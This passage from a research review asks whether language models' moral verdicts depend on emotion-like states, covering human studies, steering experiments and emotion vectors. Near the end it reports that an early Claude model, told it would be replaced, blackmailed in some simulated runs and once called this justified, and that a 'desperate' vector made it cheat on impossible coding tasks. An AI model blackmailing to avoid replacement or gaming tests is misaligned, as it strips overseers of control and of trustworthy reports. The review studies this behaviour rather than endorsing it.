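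No later study appears to have directly compared models' verdicts on failed attempts and accidents. This is a serious gap, since leniency towards failed attempts is one of the more distinctive features of the patients' judgements. Such a comparison would also avoid some of the problems with sacrificial dilemmas. In the story about the powder in the coffee, the judge only has to rate what someone else has already done, so a preference for inaction or for the word "no" can't determine the answer.

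A researcher could write new stories with the same four versions. If a model rated failed attempts as more permissible than accidents, it would share an unusual feature of the patients' judgements. If it rated them as less permissible, as people tend to, that would be weaker evidence that it has anything like human emotions, because it could have learned the same verdict from laws against attempted murder and stories about would-be killers. The researcher should also ask the model what the woman believed was in the cup, because a model that got this wrong could produce the patients' pattern by misunderstanding the story.

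## Test the model where wrongness and harm come apart

A failed poisoning hurts nobody, but people can easily explain that it was wrong because the poisoner meant to kill. Other acts seem wrong to many people even though nobody is hurt and nobody means any harm. If disgust produces these judgements, a system without disgust may only be able to reach them by learning them from people.

### Condemning an act without a reason

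Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, asked 360 adults and children in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities to judge offensive but harmless acts. In one story, a car kills a family's dog, and the family, having heard that dog meat is delicious, cooks and eats it. In another, a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags. Interviewers asked whether the act hurt anyone, whether seeing it would bother the participant, and whether someone should stop or punish the person.

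Seventy-two percent of the adults said it would bother them to see a family eat its dog, but at most a third named anyone who might come to harm. Being bothered predicted moral judgements better than perceived harm did, except among students at elite universities. The verdicts also varied with social class. In Philadelphia, 80% of the poorer adults thought someone should stop or punish the family, compared with 10% of the university students.

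In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) had an interviewer challenge such verdicts. Moral dumbfounding means sticking to a moral judgement without being able to give reasons for it. In the best-known story, adult siblings Julie and Mark sleep together once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. When a participant objected that they might have a disabled child or damage their relationship, the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled this out. Of the 31 students, 80% said at first that the act was not OK, and 68% still said so at the end. Haidt took this as support for his social intuitionist model, and took the intuition in this case to be a flash of revulsion.

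### Do people believe that nobody is harmed?

The argument depends on participants accepting that the act is harmless. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, found that they mostly don't. The researchers asked 24 students to rate, from 0 to 100, how believable parts of the story were. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep their secret (83), but not that their relationship would be unaffected (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them (20).

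In a second study, 21 of 28 students disapproved of the act. An interviewer told 19 of them that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of the 19 changed their verdict, but most dropped their reasons, and 15 of the 21 agreed at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. When the researchers asked what the students actually believed, all 21 still expected bad consequences, even though their earlier answers had looked like dumbfounding. Most of those whose answers conflicted said they had felt pressured, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if the act were harmless.

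In the third study, researchers looked for people who truly had no reason to object. Of 53 students, 14 believed both that the siblings would come to no harm and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 had still said the act was not OK. In interviews, one of them changed her verdict, another changed her principle, and a third said he had only been reporting what society thinks. The fourth still disapproved and did not resolve the contradiction.

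This seriously weakens the claim that dumbfounding is common, but one in 53 is probably too low an estimate. Royzman and colleagues excluded everyone who thought that breaking a moral norm is inherently wrong. Haidt could reply that "incest is inherently wrong" only restates the feeling. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), McHugh, McGann and colleagues reported rates of 20% and 16% in two versions of an experiment, or 32% and 24% if they also counted unsupported declarations that the act was wrong.

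People may also believe an act is harmful because they have already judged it wrong. Royzman and colleagues acknowledge that people who think an act is wrong tend to infer that it must hurt someone. Their results show that most people who condemn Julie and Mark have reasons, but not that those reasons produced the condemnation. In the third study, self-reported disgust predicted disapproval, but no longer significantly once the analysis accounted for whether students believed the relationship would survive.

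### Models and the dead dog

*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* (2025) tested three OpenAI models on harmless taboo stories of this kind: GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5, all since superseded. Their verdicts resembled people's but were slightly milder, and they were less likely to answer that someone should prevent the act. The models' ratings of an act's wrongness could be predicted from their ratings of how bothersome it was, but not from their ratings of its harm. The researchers conclude that the structure of intuitive moral judgement can emerge from language alone.

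The milder verdicts are what one would expect from a judge who knows about disgust but doesn't feel it, but there are at least two other possible explanations. One is that the models may have treated the stories as true. If people condemn Julie and Mark partly because they expect harm that the story denies, a model that accepts the denial has less to condemn. A researcher could test this by giving models the believability questions that Royzman and colleagues gave their students.

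The choice of human comparison group also matters. A model that recommended punishing the family in 40% of runs would look lenient next to the poorer Philadelphians in the 1993 study and harsh next to the students. Educated people write much of the text and many of the ratings that models learn from, so mild verdicts could reflect their opinions.

The result about harm also needs caution, because harm ratings should all be low in a set of stories designed to be harmless, and a rating that hardly varies can't predict much. Suppose a model gives four taboo acts harm ratings of 0, 0, 1 and 0 out of 10, and wrongness ratings of 3, 5, 6 and 9. Harm explains almost none of the variation in wrongness. If the set also included a mugging and a stabbing, harm would become a good predictor. The finding therefore supports the claim that models can rate an act as wrong while rating it as harmless, but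 not the broader claim that harm matters little to their moral judgements.

### What "bothersome" can mean when a model reports it

In the 1993 interviews, researchers asked participants whether they would be bothered or would not care. A person can answer by imagining the scene and noticing their reaction. A model could arrive at a high rating for bothersomeness in several ways.

The model could be predicting the reactions of people, many of whom find eating a pet revolting. To check, a researcher could ask the model to rate how much the act would bother most Americans, how much it would bother people where dog meat is ordinary food, and how much it bothers the model itself. If the third rating always matched the first, the simplest explanation would be that the model was describing Americans.

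The model's rating of how bothersome an act is could also just restate its verdict that the act is wrong. A model that has just called an act wrong may call it bothersome to be consistent. Asking the two questions in separate conversations would remove this pressure, but a model might still treat "bothersome" as a synonym for "bad". A better test would include acts that are disgusting but innocent, and acts that are wrong but not disgusting. Cleaning maggots out of a stranger's wound would bother most people, though almost nobody thinks it wrong, while fiddling one's expenses is wrong but disgusts few people. If a model's ratings of bothersomeness followed wrongness in both cases, they would not measure anything like disgust.

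Finally, the story could trigger an internal state that makes the model's verdict harsher. This would be an affective reaction in the functional sense, whether or not the model felt it. Ratings alone cannot establish this, because a model that only predicted people's judgements well would produce the same ratings. A researcher would have to change the state and see whether the verdict changed.

People's ratings raise some of the same doubts. Someone may say that an act would bother them because they already think it wrong, as rationalists would expect. But with people, researchers can also measure sweating or facial expressions, which don't depend on how participants interpret a word.

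### One set of components for many norms

Researchers can study what produces a model's verdicts by looking at its internal components. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) did this for 14 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They asked whether a model uses the same components to judge cruelty and bad manners.

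They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens, and kept the 227 pairs that five human annotators classified as they had intended. One moral pair contrasts comforting a crying child with mocking one. Other pairs involve prudence (inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip), etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host of a party), taste (trimming or hacking the hedges of a historic mansion) or evidence (verifying or trusting a surprising statistic). A further 40 pairs describe better and worse things, such as harvests, and involve no judgement of anyone's conduct.

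The model completes a phrase such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally". Its score is the total probability of 14 positive next words, such as "right", minus that of 14 negative ones, such as "wrong". The researchers then run the phrase again, but replace the output of one attention head with its output from the "comforting" version. Attention heads are components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. The change in the score is the effect of that head, e. Its share of the total is

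share of head h = |eₕ| / Σ |eᵢ|,

where the sum runs over all the heads in the model.

Liga and colleagues had used separate phrases to pick out ten heads in each model that seemed to specialise in moral answers. They compared these heads' share of the total effect on moral pairs with their share on pairs about other norms. Suppose the ten heads contribute 0.10 of a total effect of 0.50 on a moral pair, and 0.06 of 0.30 on an etiquette pair. Their effect is larger on the moral pair, but their share is 20% both times, so the ratio of the shares is 1 and the heads don't specialise in morality.

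The actual ratio, averaged over the 14 models, was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 when it didn't (0.84 to 0.96). The ten heads therefore contribute about equally to verdicts about cruelty, carelessness and rudeness. The models also depend on these heads to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable acts. In 400 sentences from an ethics benchmark, such as one about smothering a crying baby, removing the ten heads typically reduced the difference in score between the two kinds of act by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads.

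The heads may not even be specific to norms. In some extra pairs, something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle, but nobody is judging the person's conduct. Without the word "morally", the ten heads had the same share on these pairs as on the pairs about prudence, etiquette, taste and evidence, and a smaller share on pairs about things. The heads seem to help determine whether something involving a person is good or bad, whatever the standard.

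Yet the models can usually identify which standard applies. Liga and colleagues gave them five example sentences, then ended the phrase with "is a matter of". The models gave the correct standard, out of five, the highest probability 81 to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This information has a small effect on the verdict. In seven of the eight smaller models, removing an activation direction associated with moral words weakened the preference for the better moral option by 2 to 11%, and weakened other preferences less or not at all.

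This organisation suggests a simple explanation for the dead-dog result. If one general evaluation of good and bad contributes to every verdict, a model's ratings of "bothersome" and "wrong" would rise and fall together even if the model had no counterpart of disgust. Reviews of research on people gave general unpleasantness a similar role. But the explanation remains a guess, because Liga and colleagues tested much smaller models than GPT-5, and their moral pairs cover harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property and loyalty but not harmless taboos.

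Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using a theory that divides morality into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation they calculated

v = average activation on its scenarios − average activation on comparison scenarios,

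where the comparison scenarios involved other foundations or ordinary social norms. The resulting directions were distinct, and they separated Reddit posts much as human labels did. Adding a direction to a model's activations, a technique called steering, shifted its answers in the expected way. Yu and colleagues take this as support for theories on which morality has several distinct parts, and against theories that reduce it to harm.

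The two studies are compatible, because a model can represent a distinction without using it much in its verdicts. Liga and colleagues could identify the relevant standard from the output of their ten heads 83% of the time, but ten random heads worked just as well. Steering is better evidence that a representation affects those verdicts, though it can have broad effects. When Liga and colleagues added the direction that distinguishes moral phrases from phrases about other norms, the models became more likely to call something a moral matter, but they also judged everything more negatively, including the harvests.

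The sanctity direction is the obvious one to investigate for harmless taboos. If removing it made a model more tolerant of eating the dog but not of theft, the direction would contribute specifically to condemning harmless taboo violations, as disgust may do in people. If the model became equally more tolerant of both, a general evaluation of good and bad would better explain the result.

### Taboo and tragic trade-offs

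People also report how hard a choice feels. Most people treat some values, such as human life, as sacred, meaning that one shouldn't trade them for money or convenience. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, as when a company weighs its workers' safety against profit. People find this choice easy because they put the sacred value first. A routine trade-off, such as higher pay against a shorter commute, is harder. A tragic trade-off, in which two sacred values conflict, is the hardest and most distressing.

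*Crocodile Tears*, a Harvard Allen Lab study by Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, tested four models on such choices in April 2025. Newer models have since replaced all four. In one tragic case, the head of a company can afford to make a factory safer or reduce its pollution, but not both. Each model took the test 15 times and rated how difficult each choice was. The table gives the average ratings and the proportion of runs in which the model ranked the three kinds of choice as people do.

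| Model | Tragic | Routine | Taboo | Runs with the human ranking |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| GPT-4o | 5.37 | 4.88 | 2.62 | 87% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 5.20 | 5.42 | 2.93 | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3.60 | 3.80 | 1.60 | 33% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.60 | 5.61 | 2.06 | 7% |

All four models rated taboo trade-offs as the easiest, and they chose the sacred value every time. Only GPT-4o usually rated tragic choices as harder than routine ones. Claude rated the routine choices as significantly harder, which makes more sense if difficulty reflects how closely the options are balanced than if it reflects moral distress.

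The models' decisions were less like people's. People divide roughly evenly on the tragic choices, whereas the models picked the same option in 87% of runs, favouring factory safety over reducing pollution and flood prevention over vocational training. Hubbard and colleagues compare this to crocodile tears, because the models call the choice difficult and then almost always choose the same option. Kidd calls their ambivalence "purely superficial" in *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?*, from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics.

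This is too harsh, because 15 runs of one model are more like one person answering 15 times than like a population. A mother who could afford treatment for only one of her two sick children might agonise every time she imagined the choice and still always choose the younger. The models' preferences were also weaker in tragic cases (2.65 on average, where lower numbers mean a stronger preference) than in taboo cases (1.48), so their decisions did reflect some of the reported difficulty.

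The order of the options may also have affected the models' choices. The favoured option in the tragic cases was always option 1, and even in the routine cases the models chose option 1 in 26 runs and option 2 in only three. To test whether a difficulty rating reflects real difficulty, a researcher could swap the options and then gradually strengthen the case for the one the model rejected, for example by making the pollution worse. If the model really finds tragic choices hard, a smaller change should reverse its decision in the tragic cases than in the taboo cases.

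### Condemning an act and then helping with it

In the second part of the dead-dog study, GPT-5 acted as an agent that could carry out requests. It consistently condemned the taboo acts but often helped with them when asked directly. In a control scenario with an openly malicious user, it always refused. According to the study, the gap between GPT-5's judgement and its actions is a significant problem for making models behave as people want.

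People also judge more acts wrong than they think anyone should stop. The Philadelphia students in the 1993 study considered 40% of the harmless acts at least a little wrong, but thought someone should intervene in only 19%. Similarly, many people who would never eat a dog might still tell a neighbour how to cook one. We can't say whether GPT-5's conduct is unusual without knowing how often people would help. A chatbot that refused every legal request it called distasteful would also be hard to defend.

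GPT-5's verdicts on these acts followed how bothersome they were, but its refusals seem to have depended on malice or expected harm. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests and have less reason to train them to refuse disgusting ones, so the verdicts and the refusals may have come from different parts of the training. An internalist about moral judgement could take GPT-5's help as a sign that it never really judged the acts wrong. This would be easier to accept if GPT-5 had helped with every act it called wrong, but it refused in the malicious case.

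*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports a related mismatch in some of the 13 models it tested, which gave justifications from a high stage of moral development but chose actions from a lower one. The paper suggests that training teaches models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally leads to it. But stages in Kohlberg's theory describe a person's reasons, and people at the same stage can choose opposite actions, so the size of this mismatch depends on how researchers assign stages to actions.

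Matched requests would avoid that difficulty. A researcher could ask a model to help cook a pet dog that a car had killed and, in a separate conversation, to help cook a hen that had died the same way. If the model's responses described only cooking the dog as wrong but gave equal help with both, that judgement would have had no effect on the help it gave.

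## Test whether emotion changes the model's verdict

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether emotion changes a model's verdicts, but they varied different things. Take the story of Ana, who cancels Ben's lift to his job interview. A researcher could add that Ana felt remorse as she sent the message, or describe Ben sitting on the kerb in tears. The researcher could also leave the story unchanged and try to influence the model, for example by telling it that it is angry.

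These changes test different abilities. Ana's remorse is a fact of the case, and a judge who felt nothing could still treat it as a reason for leniency. Ben's tears might move the judge, but they are also evidence of how badly Ana hurt him. Only changing the judge's emotions leaves the facts of the case the same.

### The emotion of the person judged

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang took 4,678 situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong, choosing only cases that divide opinion. GPT-5.1 wrote two new versions of each, one with a positive emotion and one with a negative one. For example, one poster was buying a purebred puppy from a breeder instead of adopting from a shelter. One new version of that post opened with "Feeling joy" and the other with "Feeling remorse". The new versions included no reason for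 the emotion. Seven models rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7.

The models also rated 1,008 claims about what people deserve, in groups of four. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it is your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. Saim and Jiang added the same emotion to all four claims in a group, and counted a reversal if the unreasonable claims then got a higher average rating than the reasonable ones.

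| Judge | Change with positive emotion | Change with negative emotion | Groups reversed (positive, negative) |
|--|--|--|--|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18%, 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11%, 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14%, 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3%, 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7%, 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4%, 3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3%, 4% |
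| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 | Not tested |

Emotion shifted the ratings of small models most and barely shifted those of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. A large shift doesn't necessarily cause many reversals, because an emotion that raises the ratings of good and bad claims equally makes a model more lenient without changing how it ranks them. Positive emotion raised the ratings of claims about what people deserve by about the same amount in Qwen-3-30B (0.79) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.76), but it reversed 3% of the groups in one model and 11% in the other.

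Saim and Jiang conclude that people's ratings don't shift systematically, but only four people rated the cases, 100 each. Negative emotion lowered one person's average by 0.26 points and raised another's by 0.85. The four averages give a rough 95% confidence interval of −0.5 to +1.0 for the mean shift. People therefore probably react less harshly to negative emotion than Qwen-3-8B does, but we can't tell from these data whether they differ from Llama-3.3-70B.

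Unlike the other negative emotions, remorse raised the acceptability ratings given by most of the models and all four people. This makes sense, because someone who feels remorse recognises that she may have done wrong and seems less likely to do it again. Relief tended to lower the models' ratings, perhaps because it suggests that the person expected trouble. Some of the added phrases, such as "Out of anger", gave the person a motive, and motives matter on nearly every theory of moral judgement. A model that responds to such phrases may simply be using the information in them.

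The rating prompt may also have enlarged the effects. It showed a model all three versions together and told it to consider how much the added emotion changed the act's acceptability, which encourages the model to find a difference. A better test would show one version at a time and give the emotion an irrelevant cause. For example, if the poster is happy when she buys the puppy because her team has just won, a reader can't infer her attitude to shelters from her joy. A model that still rated the purchase as more acceptable would be responding to the emotional word itself.

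### The vividness of the suffering

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer gave 22 models a choice between keeping and breaking a moral rule. In one case, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. One variation adds the hostages' terrified screams, heard on a recording. Another states that killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes, and a third makes the hostages your own family. Each detail favours breaking the rule. The researchers measured its effect as

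shift = P(break the rule | detail added) − P(break the rule | original case).

The researchers put each version to each model 60 times, varying the format of the question and the order of the answers. Suppose a model chooses to kill the leader in 18 of 60 answers to the original case and in 27 of 60 when it reads about the screams. The probability that it chooses to kill rises from 0.30 to 0.45, a shift of 0.15. The model still refuses in most answers, so counting changed verdicts would miss the effect. For people, the probability is the share who choose to break the rule. Each of the 132 participants saw only one version of each of 20 cases.

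| Detail added | Average shift in people | Average shift in 22 models |
|--|--|--|
| The victims are family or friends | 0.122 | 0.05 |
| Vivid suffering | 0.105 | 0.06 |
| Stated consequences | 0.083 | 0.10 |

Most models' judgements shifted most when the text spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, while people's shifted more when it mentioned relatives or described suffering. The models' averages cover 108 cases and the people's only 20, so they are not strictly comparable. The ranking among people is also uncertain, because the confidence intervals for the three shifts overlap almost entirely. The participants were mostly young Europeans told to follow their gut feeling, which may have strengthened their reaction to screams and family ties. The results suggest that vivid suffering affects both people and models, but they are weaker evidence that people care more about suffering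 than about consequences.

Models can come close to the human average and still react oddly to particular cases. In the case about banning a social media user, mentioning victims' sleepless nights and anxiety completely reversed the preference of some GPT and Claude models. In cases about assisted death, descriptions of agony shifted people's verdicts but not those of most models. Sauter and Schirmer suspect that safety training fixes the models' answers on that subject.

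Models that agreed with people about the original cases did not reliably react as people did to the added details. Agreement on the original cases depends on a model's initial answer, not on how far that answer shifts when details are added. One model could match the majority of people in every original case but never change its answer. Another could be 20 points too reluctant to break any rule, and so disagree with people about most original cases, yet shift exactly as far as they do in each one. OpenHermes-2.5, a small open model, resembled the second. It agreed with people on only 35% of the original cases, but its shifts for vivid suffering had the highest correlation with theirs (.61). Llama-3.1-70B agreed on 45% and had a correlation of −.12.

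Models that agreed more with people on the original cases also tended to agree more with them on how verdicts shift when suffering is made vivid. The correlation is about .47 across all 22 models, but it falls to about .26 without GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, the two that agreed best on the original cases. With only 20 cases, a model's shifts need a correlation of about .45 with people's to be statistically distinguishable from chance, and only two models reached that. A model's agreement with people on the original cases is therefore weak evidence of how it will respond to a victim's distress.

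In the hostage case, the people screaming are the ones the killing would save. The experiment therefore tests something like compassion for them, not the horror of killing that might explain the footbridge verdict. To test for that horror, a researcher would describe the man's fall from the bridge as vividly as the fear of the five people on the track. The extra detail about him should make people less willing to push him.

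### Asking the judge how it feels

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, examined the judge rather than the story. Participants watched one player split 30 points with another, in splits ranging from 15–15 to 20–10. Participants had 10 points each and could accept the split or spend between 0 and 9 points to reduce the first player's earnings to nothing. Doing so benefited neither them nor the second player. They rated how pleasant and how activated they felt, from −100 to 100, after seeing the split and again after deciding.

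The study compared 1,159 people with 4,068 model agents. The agents came from only four models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1), so they were not independent judges. Each model played 1,017 characters, each with the age, gender and questionnaire scores of one human participant.

People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models tended to accept equal splits and punish nearly every unequal one, even 16 to 14. In every model except GPT-3.5, unpleasant feelings were more closely linked to punishment than in people. Wu and colleagues estimated what each factor contributed by training a program to predict the decisions from the unfairness of the split, the cost and the observer's emotion ratings. Separately, they removed the emotion questions to see whether asking them had made a difference.

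| Judge | How far emotion encouraged punishment | How far cost discouraged it | Asking about emotion multiplied the odds of punishment by about |
|--|--|--|--|
| People | 0.19 | 0.29 | 2 |
| o3-mini | 0.57 | 0.23 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08 | −0.14 | 170 |

GPT-3.5's negative figure means that it punished more when punishment cost more. The other models took cost into account, but less than people did. This is hardly surprising, since people could exchange their points for a little money, and points are worth nothing to a model.

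The first column also needs care, because if a model both reports a bad feeling and punishes whenever the split is unequal, a statistical analysis can't reliably separate the effect of the inequality from the effect of the reported feeling.

The last column is better evidence because the researchers controlled whether the questions appeared. Wu and colleagues infer that the models' decisions may arise from an intermediate emotional state. But if the questions worked by strengthening such a state, one would expect them to matter most in the models whose emotion ratings best predicted their decisions. Instead, they had by far the largest effect on GPT-3.5, whose ratings predicted almost nothing about its decisions. One could reply that emotion already drove o3-mini's decisions so strongly that asking about it could add little. A simpler explanation is that the questions cue a model to treat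 feelings as relevant, and that after writing a very negative rating, it tends to give a decision that fits.

As a control, Wu and colleagues had some human participants solve sums and mark the answers on the same kind of grid that others used for their emotions. The sums did not increase punishment. The researchers don't appear to have run this control on the models. It would be even more useful to ask a model to rate how another observer would feel. If that raised punishment just as much as rating its own emotions, the effect would not depend on the model's own state.

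### Prompted and steered emotion

The most direct comparison of ways to change the judge is in Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues' *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which mainly tested Qwen3-4B, a small model that can reason before it answers. The researchers induced emotions by two methods. In one, the prompt told the model to pretend to feel an emotion and usually gave examples. In the other, they steered the model by changing its internal activations:

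new h = h + β × v / ‖v‖.

Here h is the model's internal state at one token, v is a direction that separates emotional from neutral text, and β sets the strength. Dividing v by its length ‖v‖ keeps only its direction. The prompt stays the same, with no added text about fear or anger.

The difference was clearest when the model chose between a certain sum and a gamble. With a fear prompt, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. With steering, it gambled less than usual but still took better gambles more often than worse ones, as frightened people tend to. The written reasoning of a larger model from the same family, Qwen3-8B, also differed. When prompted, it wrote that the user wanted it to act afraid and worked out what a frightened person would choose. Under strong steering, it lost track of the question and wrote that it was shaking. The steered behaviour looks more like human fear,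 but some of it may just be confusion.

In the moral tests, Qwen3-4B read short stories and rated how harmful an act was and how strongly to condemn it. Disgust made the model condemn acts more strongly, whether it came from the prompt or from steering. The model still condemned acts more strongly when it rated them as more harmful, so disgust did not replace harm as a basis for its verdicts.

By contrast, disgust from an unrelated source hardly changes people's verdicts, once unpublished studies are taken into account. The prompted model may therefore have reproduced a popular belief about how disgusted people judge, rather than how they actually judge. Its training text probably contains that belief, along with the early experiments that seemed to confirm it.

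This explanation works less well for steering, because the prompt didn't mention disgust. But the direction for disgust may also carry general negativity, like the direction that made Liga and colleagues' models judge even harvests more harshly. To check, a researcher could ask the steered model to rate things that nobody is to blame for, such as bad weather. If those ratings also got worse, the model would have become more negative about everything, which would be enough to explain its harsher moral verdicts.

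Tak and colleagues found other signs that the induced states are not very specific. Steered anger made the model assign harsher punishments in legal cases, as anger does in people. But it also made the model more generous to people on welfare, whereas angry people give them less. The researchers suggest that their direction for anger may mix anger at a person with outrage at injustice.

### Who over-responds, and to what

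How strongly a model responds to emotion, compared with people, varies with the model and the test. Qwen-3-8B, which appears in both of the studies that altered the story, apparently responded more than people did to a word for an emotion but less to a description of distress. When a poster expressed a positive emotion, its ratings rose by an average of 1.21 points on a seven-point scale, about six times the average rise among the four human raters. When victims suffered vividly, its probability of breaking a rule rose by 0.07, compared with 0.105 in people. GPT-5.1 changed little in either study, and vivid suffering shifted its probability of breaking a rule by 0.04.

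Larger models in the same family reacted less to the emotion labels in Saim and Jiang's study. In Sauter and Schirmer's study, however, the four open models with more than 10 billion parameters moved about twice as far in response to vivid suffering as the smaller ones (0.09 compared with 0.05). These findings are compatible, because a more capable model should learn to give less weight to an unexplained "Feeling joy", which is poor evidence about whether an act is wrong, and more weight to a scream, which is good evidence that someone is suffering. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic moved less than their predecessors. They also kept to the rules more firmly, perhaps because of their training.

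Emotion still affected models when they used reasoning. When Sauter and Schirmer turned on reasoning in GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B, the shifts for vivid suffering fell by less than 0.01. In the punishment game, the two reasoning models weighed cost in a more human way, but their decisions were also more closely tied to the emotions they reported. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning made models more consistent but could also make them more susceptible to an induced emotion. If a model reasons from the premise that it is angry, careful reasoning can lead it to whatever an angry person would do. A reasoning model therefore still needs testing with emotional prompts, especially if users can tell it how to feel.

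These experiments mostly added emotion to a case or a judge. They show that emotional input can change a model's verdict, but not that its ordinary verdicts depend on an emotion-like state. A sad story can sway even a judge who normally decides by the rule book. To test whether ordinary verdicts depend on such a state, a researcher has to remove it and see whether the verdicts change.

Sauter and Schirmer came closest to testing this. They compared the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on plain and vivid versions of the same cases, and found a direction that represented the difference. When they subtracted it, vivid suffering no longer made the model more willing to break rules. But they built the direction mainly from cases where the vivid version had made the model more willing to break a rule, so it may represent that willingness rather than a reaction to suffering.

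To test the footbridge verdict, a researcher would first have to find a direction for horror or fear without using any moral cases, as Tak and colleagues did with their emotional text. She would then subtract it while the model judged pushing a man off a bridge and dropping him through a trapdoor. If the two verdicts moved closer together, while the model still distinguished killing one person to save five from killing one to save two, its verdict on the push would depend on something that has some of the same effects as horror. Researchers have also identified emotion vectors in Claude, a far more capable model than the ones Tak and colleagues steered, so the test need not be limited to small models.

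## Look inside the model for states that act as emotions do

If a language model has an internal state that works like horror, it does not lack emotions in the functional sense, and its verdict on the footbridge case may depend on that state. The most detailed search for such states comes from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. Emotion vectors are directions in the model's activations that correspond to the concepts of particular emotions.

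### How to find an emotion vector

The researchers chose 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and 100 topics, such as a student learning that she didn't get a scholarship. For every combination, Claude wrote 12 one-paragraph stories about a character who felt that emotion, about 205,000 in all. The researchers told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey guilt, for example, through what the character did, said and thought.

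The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations. They averaged these over all the tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and over all the stories about the same emotion. Much of what remains has nothing to do with guilt, such as the fact that the text is a story. Subtracting the average for all emotions removes it:

v(guilty) = average activation in guilty stories − average activation across all emotions.

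Suppose an activation consisted of only two numbers, with an average of (5, 3) in the guilty stories and (5, 1) across all emotions. The guilt vector would be the difference, (0, 2). Its first number is zero because that part of the activation is the same whatever the character feels. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, though. The initial vectors also responded to some things unrelated to emotion, so the researchers ran emotionally neutral conversations through the model, found the directions that accounted for half of the variation in its activations, and removed these from every vector.

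Vectors built from fiction might detect only the clichés of fiction, so Sofroniew and colleagues tested them on requests that implied an emotion without naming it. In one, a user has forgotten his mother's birthday, and she has found out that he was at a party. The vector for the intended emotion generally responded strongly. In a stricter test, a user says he feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more, and only the dose varies. When it rose from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later stages of processing. The user sounds cheerful in both versions, so the vector was responding to the danger of the dose rather than to emotional words or the user's mood.

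### What happens when researchers change the vectors

To find out whether the vectors affect what the model does, the researchers first measured its preferences. They asked it to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and used the answers to calculate Elo scores, the kind used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. The more an activity activated the "blissful" vector, the higher it tended to score (a correlation of .71). For the "hostile" vector, the correlation was −.74.

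The researchers then added a vector to the model's activations while it processed half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that was chosen half the time would be chosen 77% of the time after gaining 212 points and 15% of the time after losing 303. Across 35 vectors, the effect of adding a vector closely followed its original correlation with preference (.85). However, the added vector was half as large as a typical activation, so the experiment shows that these vectors can change preferences, but not how much they contribute without this intervention.

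Much smaller changes affected the model's conduct. In a simulated company, an early version of the model learned that it would be replaced and found material it could use for blackmail. It used blackmail in 22% of runs. The rate rose to 72% when the researchers added the "desperate" vector and fell to zero when they added the "calm" vector. Adding "happy" or "sad" also made blackmail less common, so the effect doesn't depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant. The "desperate" vector also led the model to cheat more often on impossible programming tasks, sometimes without any sign of desperation in what it wrote.

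None of these experiments directly measured moral verdicts. The preference scores come closest, but disliking a task is different from judging it wrong. A model could avoid helping with fraud because its developers trained it to refuse, and a person could dislike formatting data without any moral objection to it. In the blackmail experiment, when the researchers subtracted the "nervous" vector, blackmail became more common and the model expressed few moral reservations. In one run, it argued that the blackmail was ethically justified. Perhaps a state like nervousness normally supports moral hesitation. But the observation about moral reservations comes from reading transcripts, and the model was defending its own conduct, which people also do without changing their view of blackmail in general.

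### No lasting emotional state

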